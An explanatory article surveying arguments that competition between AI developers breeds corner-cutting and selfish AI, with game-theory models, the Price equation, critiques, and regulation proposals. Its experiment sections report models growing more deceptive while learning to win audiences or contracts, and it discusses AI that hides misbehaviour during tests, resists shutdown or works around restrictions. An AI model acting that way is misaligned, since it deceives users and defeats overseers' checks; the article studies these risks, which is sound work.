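# Proposed remedies for AI races and for selection among AI systems

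## What problem are the remedies meant to solve?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop and deploy artificial intelligence faster and less carefully than they would if their rivals also held back. Companies compete for customers and investors, and states for military and economic advantage. Even people who would rather go slowly may hurry because they think they will lose otherwise, which gives their rivals a reason to hurry too. Proposed remedies include safety rules, lawsuits, treaties, public ownership and a coalition of AI systems that would keep other AI systems in check.

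Three long texts from 2023 set out the problem and most of these proposals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would tend to fill the world with AI systems that spread at human expense. He wanted to show that ordinary commercial and military pressure would be enough to cause this, even without a flaw in training or a blunder by one laboratory. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sorted the dangers into malicious use, AI races, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape control, and suggested measures against each. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, then at the Center for the Governance of AI, wrote about competition in general, with AI as one case, and asked whether it might carry the world in a direction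 that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls that an "evolutionary future", leaves open whether it would be bad, and warns that attempts to prevent it could bring serious risks of their own.

Two arguments recur in these texts. The race argument is that sensible people still choose speed even though each of them knows the danger. The selection argument is about outcomes, and it would hold even if nobody made a deliberate choice.

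### The race argument

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, to survive commercial competition, careful AI developers drift towards the practices of their careless rivals. Rigorous safety procedures take time, so a company that follows them reaches the market later than one that does not, and may lose the market altogether.

Most of their evidence comes from older industries. Ford was losing American customers to foreign manufacturers through the 1960s and planned to produce a new car, the Pinto, in 25 months. It reached buyers early, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed out an updated aircraft with a new stability system and too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and staff training as its profits fell, and in December 1984 a gas leak from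 the plant killed thousands.

Such cases show that competition can make safety worse, but not how often it does, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for how they ended. Their paper also describes the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown, which happened with little or no competitive pressure, so AI accidents would still happen without AI races.

One example from the AI industry concerns people who set out to be careful. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals and adopted a "capped-profit" structure. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which meant to put safety first but also came to regard commercial products as necessary. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Hendrycks points out that the expectation of losing was enough to change what the developers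 did, without anyone having to go bankrupt.

A simple hypothetical game shows why good intentions are not enough. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are made up rather than taken from these texts, and they measure how well each developer does by its own standards.

| | Developer B is careful | Developer B is fast |
|---|---|---|
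| Developer A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Developer A is fast | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that becomes careful while the other stays fast drops from 1 to 0.

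This structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player gains by switching alone, is for both to go fast. The exact numbers matter little as long as they meet the general condition Hendrycks gives in the textbook, which here means that speed scores higher than care against both a careful rival (5 rather than 3) and a fast one (1 rather than 0). A remedy that reverses both comparisons makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If a remedy reverses only the first, mutual care becomes stable but mutual haste remains stable too, so each developer will be careful only if it trusts the other to be.

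Some prisoner's dilemmas are best left alone. In one of Hendrycks's textbook examples, two shopkeepers keep undercutting each other. A truce would raise both their profits, but their customers would pay higher prices. If AI races are different, it is because of an externality, meaning harm to people who take no part in an activity and receive nothing for it. The table above counts only the two developers' gains and losses, so it would leave out the harm if a badly tested system also hurt a million bystanders. Even the outcome that gives the developers 3 each might then involve more risk than the public would accept.

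With more than two developers, the dilemma becomes a collective action problem, in which each party does best for itself by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it. Suppose that general restraint is worth b to each developer and that each gives up c by holding back. If the others hold back, a developer ends up with b − c if it joins them and b if it races. If the others race, a developer that holds back loses c and gains nothing. The problem gets worse with more developers, since restraint by one developer in twenty hardly changes the total risk. Repeated dealings can help, because a developer can race when others race and hold back when they do, but Hendrycks warns against expecting repetition alone to produce cooperation.

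The textbook borrows a model in which two rivals each name the probability of disaster they will tolerate. Whoever tolerates more wins the prize unless the disaster happens, and both bear the risk. If the disaster is exactly as bad as the prize is good, the model predicts that they will push the risk up to about 33%. At that level, a rival with an even chance of winning gets the prize one time in three and suffers the disaster one time in three, so the expected gains and losses cancel out. Hendrycks calls this a toy model, and it assumes a lot, including that both rivals understand the contest in the same way. The assumption about the size of the disaster is the most doubtful, because few people would consider human extinction only as bad as a commercial success is good. A government that expects defeat to destroy it might come closer to that view.

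Both of Hendrycks's 2023 papers use an example of that kind, with hypothetical figures. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI systems if they give weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. In March, Hendrycks had put the chance of defeat at 100% if the enemy gives its own AI systems more power. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10% risk, even though losing control could mean the end of humanity.

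Whether leaders automate depends on which losses they count. Suppose, generously, that automation would eliminate a 99% chance of defeat, while carrying a 10% chance of losing control. A leader who compares expected losses will then automate unless losing control is at least 9.9 times as bad as losing the war (0.99 divided by 0.10). A leader who thinks only of the regime may put that ratio near 1, though anyone who gives weight to all of humanity would put it far higher. The enemy's leaders make the same calculation. If both sides automate and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither side gains the advantage that made the risk seem worthwhile.

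Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither is aggressive, because each arms in response to the other and reads the other's precautions as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Hendrycks applies the idea to military AI in his textbook, citing the Cold War nuclear build-up as a precedent.

### The selection argument

Competition can also change the world without anyone calculating what to do. Assadi's example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers ate worse and suffered more disease than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. On this reading of the evidence, which Assadi treats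 only as plausible, agriculture spread because farming communities outlasted the others, without anyone choosing it for humanity.

Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI. He starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Natural selection operates wherever all three hold, and none of them requires genes or even living things.

- **Variation** means that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt systems to their own purposes. He thinks it less likely that a single system will leap overnight from incompetence to mastery of everything.
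- **Retention** means that later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build new versions on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse architectures, data sets and training environments. Exact copying is unnecessary; some similarity between one generation and the next is enough.
- **Differential fitness** means that some variants spread more than others. Fitness, in this sense, is a measure of how widely an AI system or its features spread, and a system can be very fit without being any good.

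It is hard to dispute that selection operates in the software industry. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for better products, and Microsoft then built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's features thus spread even to a competitor's product. AI developers face the same selection pressure, because people copy, buy or imitate systems with some traits more than others.

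Hendrycks's next claim, which is disputed, is that the traits that spread will often be selfish ones. He uses "selfish" roughly as a biologist would, to describe an AI that behaves in ways that spread its own features at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, spreads its own genes without planning to. An AI system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and one that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Hendrycks also expects a system that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law to do better on the whole than one that must never break it, because the first has all the options of the second plus some profitable extra ones.

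Although people decide which AI systems to build and keep, Hendrycks argues that competition limits developers' freedom to breed docile ones the way people bred dogs from wolves. A company under pressure to survive passes that pressure on by picking the most competitive system, and if it declines to, another company will do so. He accepts that the pressure could be weak if AI systems changed slowly, if there were few different ones, or if competition were mild. Lewontin's conditions therefore establish that some selection takes place, but not how strong it is or which traits it favors. Critics dispute the direction of selection most, and Hendrycks himself grants in the textbook that being safer than the alternatives may help an AI system to spread.

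### How a small advantage adds up

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived, turns the three conditions into bookkeeping. In the textbook Hendrycks writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_ω(Δz)

Here z is some trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, ω, is the number of descendants an individual leaves compared with the average. Cov(ω, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. E_ω(Δz) is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted toward parents with more offspring. In words, a population's average changes because some variants spread more than others and because offspring differ from their parents.

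Invented figures can illustrate the equation. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI systems break rules when doing so is advantageous, that these 10 spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest, and that every copy behaves like its original. When the other 90 systems have produced 90 copies, the 10 rule-breakers have produced 12. Rule-breakers then make up 12 of the 102 copies, or 11.8%, up from 10% of the original systems.

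The equation gives the same answer. Here z is 1 for a rule-breaker and 0 for any other system, so z̄ starts at 0.10. The average system leaves 1.02 copies, so a rule-breaker's relative fitness is 1.2 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.176. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.176 − 0.10 × 1, or 0.0176. The second term is zero because copies behave like their originals. The new z̄ is therefore 0.10 + 0.0176, or 0.1176.

The rule-breakers' share rises by less than two percentage points in the first generation, but their ratio to other systems grows by a fifth in every generation. Their share is about 41% after ten generations and 81% after twenty. Nobody in this example wanted rule-breaking, but it spread because each buyer chose the system that performed a little better. Twenty generations may not take long, since a generation is one round of copying and replacement, and Hendrycks thinks that AI systems could eventually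 go through many rounds in minutes.

None of this can show that real AI systems behave this way. The equation holds for car designs and folk tunes as well as for birds, and the figure of 1.2 is an assumption. The covariance would also be the same if rule-breaking merely accompanied some other feature that buyers liked, so the more careful statement of Lewontin's conditions, in the appendix to the March paper, requires the trait itself to cause part of the extra spread. The equation does offer a way to sort remedies, because people might change either of its two terms.

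Remedies can change what spreads by making rule-breaking less profitable. If fines, bans or lost contracts cancelled the extra sales that rule-breaking brings, rule-breakers would spread as fast as the rest instead of 1.2 times as fast. The covariance between rule-breaking and rate of spread would fall to zero, and the share of rule-breakers would stay at 10%. If harsher penalties made rule-breakers spread 0.9 times as fast as the rest, their share would shrink to about 3.7% in ten generations.

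They can also change what developers pass on. Suppose developers retrain 15% of the rule-breakers in each new generation to stop breaking rules. Selection raises the share of rule-breakers from 10% to 11.76%, and retraining brings it back to 10%. The second term in the equation is now −0.0176, which cancels the first.

Developers must keep retraining rule-breakers to maintain this balance, and small changes in the proportion they retrain can shift it substantially. If they retrained only 10% of rule-breakers, the rule-breakers' share would rise until it settled at 40%. If they retrained more than a sixth, rule-breakers would eventually disappear. That threshold is higher when rule-breakers spread faster. If they spread 1.5 times as fast as other systems, retraining 15% of them would let their share rise to 55%, instead of holding it at 10% as before. Retraining also costs money, and a developer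 that pays for it while its rivals do not is in the position that receives a payoff of 0 in the two-developer game. Competition between developers therefore discourages the retraining needed to limit the spread of rule-breakers. Hendrycks regards technical work on safer AI as necessary but insufficient, and wants institutions that address the competition itself.

### Where the remedies come from

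Assadi identifies three things that could stop competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. Strong coordination among many states could do the same without a central ruler. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If competition continues whenever all three are missing, the probability of a future nobody chose is at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi endorses no particular figures, but if each had a 50% chance of appearing, given that the earlier ones had not, that minimum would be 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, each chance would have to be about 79%.

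Hendrycks and colleagues are more concrete. Their chapter on races contains three of the main proposals:

- **Safety regulation** would hold developers to a common standard, so that care no longer means falling behind.
- **International coordination** would extend common standards to states, through anything from informal agreements to treaties. They think it would work best with enforcement and with verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.
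- **Public control** would put governments in charge of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for a wide range of tasks. One version is a joint project on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

The same chapter also asks for records of training data, human oversight of important decisions and better defences against cyberattack.

In the June paper's chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues propose making developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, perhaps under strict liability, which would require them to pay whether or not they were careless. Liability is also relevant to races, because making developers pay for harm to others would reduce the reward for speed.

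In the March paper, Hendrycks discusses an AI Leviathan alongside regulation and treaties. He means a coalition of AIs, with human help, that bands together against any AI that tries to dominate. The idea does not appear in the June chapter on races.

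## Does competition really breed selfish AI, and could better design alone prevent it?

Weakening competition between AI developers would have serious drawbacks, and the case for it depends on whether competition favours selfish AI. If customers and engineers would reject selfish systems anyway, better engineering might be enough. Several critics of Hendrycks think he has not shown that they wouldn't, and since 2025 researchers have begun to test this experimentally.

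### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments. Economics and evolutionary biology have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one that allowed for two facts about people.

People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and Cowen doubts that most people want ruthless assistants any more than they want ruthless employees. People can also write principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the employer (the principal) cannot observe its effort. An agent that does not mind risk can take on the whole gain or loss from its work, and then has a full incentive to do it well. An agent that dislikes risk will want some guaranteed pay and will shirk a little.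 If AI systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them and they would stop spreading.

The earlier invented example of rule-breaking AI systems shows how much customers' tastes could matter. Suppose customers dislike rule-breaking and drop every rule-breaker they catch. If they catch more than one in six each generation, the rule-breakers lose their advantage and their share shrinks. If they catch only one in ten, that share still climbs from 10% to about 34% in twenty generations.

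So Cowen's point can reverse Hendrycks's result only where buyers notice and mind the bad behaviour. A company may not notice or mind if its sales system lies to other people. Contracts have a similar weakness, because an employer can only reward results it can measure.

Researchers are still working out what fuller models should contain. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying how AI companies, users and regulators adapt to one another. In some of the simple models they review, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to sustain cooperation in a whole population, although this depends on how strongly selection acts.

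### Wild animals or domestic ones?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They point out that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. People often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, but AI developers can see what they are selecting.

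On this view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. A minimal sense is enough to show that AI systems undergo it, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only if selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich report that, in an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. They agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection happens, but argue that it greatly affects which traits selection favours.

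They also think that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most Darwinian cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring along separate family lines. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes, borrow freely from competitors and can partly predict what a change will do. Above all, people decide which systems get a successor and build it themselves, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-4 with GPT-5.

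Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill, so safety depends on what the breeders want. This concedes a lot to the race argument, which is about what breeders want when they are afraid of losing.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for customers, even though individual firms cut corners, such as Boeing in the case described earlier. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements that helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to lower its standards. But Boudry and Friederich say that strict regulation, liability law and customers' wish for safety have to shape the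 selection pressure, so their argument offers little reassurance about a race without rules.

AI may also be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers know how a reactor core can melt and can design against it. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways, and its makers do not fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich grant both points, but answer that breeders shaped plants and animals for centuries without understanding heredity, so people can guide selection without understanding its mechanism. However, those breeders also accidentally produced some poisonous potato varieties.

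One objection is that an AI system could work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this is close to circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For natural selection to cause that selfishness, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively. This is a good answer to scenarios about scheming machines. It works less well against Hendrycks's point that a product may sell because it seems useful when it isn't, since that can happen without any hidden motive.

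The two sides agree about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich would expect selfish and domineering systems to emerge and put human societies in grave danger. Systems could go feral by accident or because somebody made it happen on purpose.

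A debate in 2026 centred on the same distinction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that even the evolutionary methods now used in cutting-edge AI are breeding, because people choose the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the first remedy Müller and his co-authors propose is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control. Boudry and Friederich also want people to keep control of reproduction, so the dispute is mostly about how close the danger is.

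Hendrycks argues that even without feral AI, human control over selection may weaken gradually, because competition can dampen the effect of safety measures. He expects people to check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without a mistake, because checking costs money. Each decision to stop is sensible at the time. Buyers also choose what is useful to them now, and a chatbot that is a delightful companion may leave its users unwilling to switch it off. People's preference for AI that pleases them, which reassures Cowen, is part of the problem in Hendrycks's account.

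He also finds such a trend in the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a network learns from examples or practice, because it performed better and could do more, although they understood the results less well. This is evidence that developers gave up a safety property for performance, but not that they chose selfish systems.

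Hendrycks stresses that AI developers also compete with one another. The comparison with dogs fails here because a family with a gentle dog loses nothing when a neighbour buys a fierce one, whereas a company with a scrupulous AI system may lose customers to a company without one.

### Experiments on competition and deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. The model wrote two versions of each item, and twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. A variant called text feedback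 also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each version.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rates come from contests against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages, before → after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages, before → after |
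|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

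Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, although the reported figure was 78.

Some of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, but two runs of the same check on the untrained model's pitches had found 7 and 10. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter on the same task. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement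 of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That confirms that the training made the model more persuasive, but those people had no particular reason to look for falsehoods. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can check claims elsewhere and punish fabrication. Still, the experiment complicates Cowen's argument, because some of the models became less honest as they learned to please their audience.

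In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over several steps) bid against each other for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, bidders had private information about their true costs and abilities, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. All six models in the study won more often and deceived more after rewriting their instructions.

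Competition did not introduce the deception, however, because the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision. Each agent also revised its instructions only once, so the experiment showed individual learning rather than selection among agents. When Ying and colleagues steered agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contest, but the auditor, again GPT-4o, counted more than five deceptive claims per session from it, so its wins don't show that honesty pays. The arena also left out long-term reputation, which would give real bidders a reason to tell the truth.

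*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the process Hendrycks describes. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not scheme.

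In the accuracy market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the token market, there was no penalty for mistakes, but an agent lost one unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word). Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and one surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps.

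Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but rewording the prompts may have improved them even without selection, which would explain part of the rise in the accuracy market. Rewording cannot explain the fall in the token market, where selection worked in the opposite direction.

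Boudry and Friederich could cite this result, since the direction of selection depended on what the market charged for. Hendrycks could cite it too, since the market's rules did not reward wrong answers, which spread only because cheap answers tended to be wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about that link. A real customer would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the worry is greater for work that customers cannot or do not check.

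Selection can favour cooperation as well. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a giving game and the top half of each generation survived. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Since both faced the same kind of competition, the difference suggests that design matters.

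### Designing safer systems

Hendrycks's technical remedies start with training objectives, the measures of success that training pushes a system to improve. In one boat-racing game, an AI was trained to score points by hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. Cowen thinks two of the paper's other stories about bad incentives are anomalous, and one of them probably false, but the boat race involved a real AI system. Training on human ratings has a similar flaw. People reward answers they believe to be true, so a system with more knowledge than its raters may learn to give the answers they expect.

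An objective can also promote one value at the expense of the others. To guard against this, Hendrycks suggests a simulated moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral theories debate, bargain and vote, and the AI acts on the outcome. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. In his example, utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total wellbeing, is given a 40% chance of being true. Kantianism, which forbids treating reasoning beings merely as means, is given 30%, as is virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character.

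In a parliament of 100 delegates, the 40 utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital minds that could produce more happiness from the same resources. An AI that followed only the likeliest theory, here utilitarianism, would do so. In the parliament, the utilitarians lack a majority, and the 30 Kantians firmly oppose the plan but care less about how happy people are. The two groups can therefore agree to leave humanity in place, as the Kantians want, and to make human lives go as well as possible, as the utilitarians want. Their proposal passes with 70 votes.

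The deal is not guaranteed. The utilitarians would also have 70 votes if they won over the virtue ethicists, whom Hendrycks leaves out of the bargain. If people gave utilitarianism a 55% chance of being right, its delegates could pass anything by simple majority. Somebody has to choose the weights and the voting rules, and those choices may decide the result. Hendrycks claims only that a moral parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely.

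An artificial conscience is a separate module that examines the actions an AI system is considering and blocks the immoral ones, even when no person is watching. Hendrycks reports some success with early versions. To work in a powerful system, the module would have to withstand the system's attempts to remove it.

Researchers can also reverse-engineer a neural network, which may reveal the mechanisms behind its behaviour and any plans it does not disclose. They could train other networks to do some of the searching. Hendrycks warns that large networks may remain too complex for people to understand. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dangers, because an AI system could sincerely believe that a harmful plan was safe. People deceive themselves too. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

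### Why better design may not be enough

A system can learn to pass a test without acquiring the quality the test is meant to measure. When the US government required cars to pass emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during testing, so its cars polluted more on the road than in the test. Hendrycks fears that an AI system could likewise learn to recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but selection could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If developers discard every system that misbehaves during testing, they will still keep any that misbehave only elsewhere.

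Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous systems and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous systems get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if all three miss the same systems, 20% get through. Inspecting a model's internals is valuable partly because it may catch systems that pass every behavioural test.

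In 2026, developers reported cases in which models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These reports show that current training leaves gaps, but not that market selection is to blame, since a model trained to complete tasks might learn to treat a restriction as another obstacle.

Even a flawless design would protect only the systems that used it. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They did the same kind of training on Qwen and Llama, which they could run themselves. A campaign that wanted a more persuasive model could also switch to one it could run itself.

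An artificial conscience also lowers profits if it blocks actions that are profitable but wrong, which gives an advantage to rivals that leave it out. The earlier invented example showed how far even a modest advantage of that kind can spread rule-breaking. Hendrycks therefore calls internal safeguards necessary but not sufficient. Aviation supports him on this point, since Boudry and Friederich credit its safety record to regulation as well as better engineering.

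## Can safety regulation stop developers from cutting corners to win?

Regulation would make safeguards compulsory, so no developer could get ahead by leaving them out. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rules to lead to better safety methods. A company that cannot sell its product without a safeguard has a good reason to pay engineers to develop one.

Proponents of safety regulation attach conditions to it. Governments should write the rules before a catastrophe. The rules should give an advantage to companies with higher safety standards, not to those with more money and better lawyers. Regulators should have independent staff and several sources of expertise, because an agency that learns everything from the largest companies may come to see the problem as they do.

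### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier two-developer game, a developer gains 2 by being fast instead of careful if its rival is careful, and 1 if its rival is fast. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator detects half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 4, and if it detects one in ten, the penalty must be more than 20.

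A penalty that is too small can reduce racing but reward the company more willing to break the rules. If the expected penalty is 1.5, a developer that races against a careful rival gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by being careful. Each developer therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In the stable outcomes, one developer races and gets 3.5 while the other holds back and gets 0.

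Fixed penalties also deter less as the prize grows. If every payoff in the game became ten times as large, the expected penalty would have to exceed 20 instead of 2. A rule that keeps unsafe products off the market avoids this problem, because a developer that breaks it loses the sales, however much they are worth. But the regulator then has to examine products before their release and know what to look for.

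### When would rules help?

Han had already modelled this question with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In the simplest version of their race, a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one and always beats it. Developers of the same type share the prize equally on average. A careless developer loses its winnings to a disaster with probability p. The model counts winnings per unit of time, so developers gain by finishing early.

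If the prize for a careful developer is 1 per unit of time, two careful developers get 1/2 each, and two careless ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. The pair is better off being careful when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)s, and leaves the other with nothing. Developers in the model imitate whoever does better, so carelessness tends to spread if careless developers get more than careful ones against an even mix of both types. This happens when p is less than 1 − 1/(3s).

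If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, those two limits are about 33% and 78%. Between the limits, developers race although they would all be better off being careful, so a rule could help. Above 78%, the danger deters them without a rule. Below 33%, letting them race gives a better outcome in the model, and the four researchers warn that regulating every case alike could do harm.

That last result depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, a careless developer loses only its own winnings. If a disaster also caused bystanders losses worth ten times the prize, the lower limit would fall from 33% to about 3%, because the loss to society would be eleven times as large. The model also assumes that everyone knows the risk, but AI developers do not.

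Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users, developers and regulators together, and assumed that regulating properly is costly. In the model, safe development spread only when regulators had an incentive to regulate properly. Governments could provide that incentive by rewarding effective regulators, which worked to some extent if the AI was not too risky for users. Users could also provide it by trusting AI only where the regulator was effective, which worked if regulation was not too expensive. However, users would need to know which regulators were effective, which is a lot to expect. In their research agenda, Han and colleagues propose using such models to compare standards, audits and schemes for sharing exceptional profits.

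### The aviation analogy

Supporters of AI regulation often point to American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, oversees airlines, and can take away their right to operate. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years.

But rules were only part of the reason. The FAA gives much of the credit to shared information. In the late 1990s it began to let pilots, mechanics and others report safety problems without punishment. Airlines also pooled their flight data. The pooled data showed, for example, that pilots were growing used to false alarms from a system that warns them when they fly too close to the ground. A joint group of officials and industry found what was causing the false alarms and reduced their number. Airlines adopt that group's measures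 voluntarily. *Pillars of Safety*, an FAA speech given around the agency's sixtieth anniversary, said it would be untrue to credit the agency with every improvement. Nobody knows how far deaths would have fallen with the same aircraft and weaker rules.

AI regulators would also lack much of what made aviation safety possible. Airlines operate huge numbers of similar flights, so small failures are common enough to study, and the rest of the industry can learn from even a terrible crash. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood" and want AI rules to come before the accidents, which means regulators would have to write them without the accident records that aviation had. Passengers also have a strong interest in airline safety because they are on the plane, whereas an AI system might harm people who never bought or used it.

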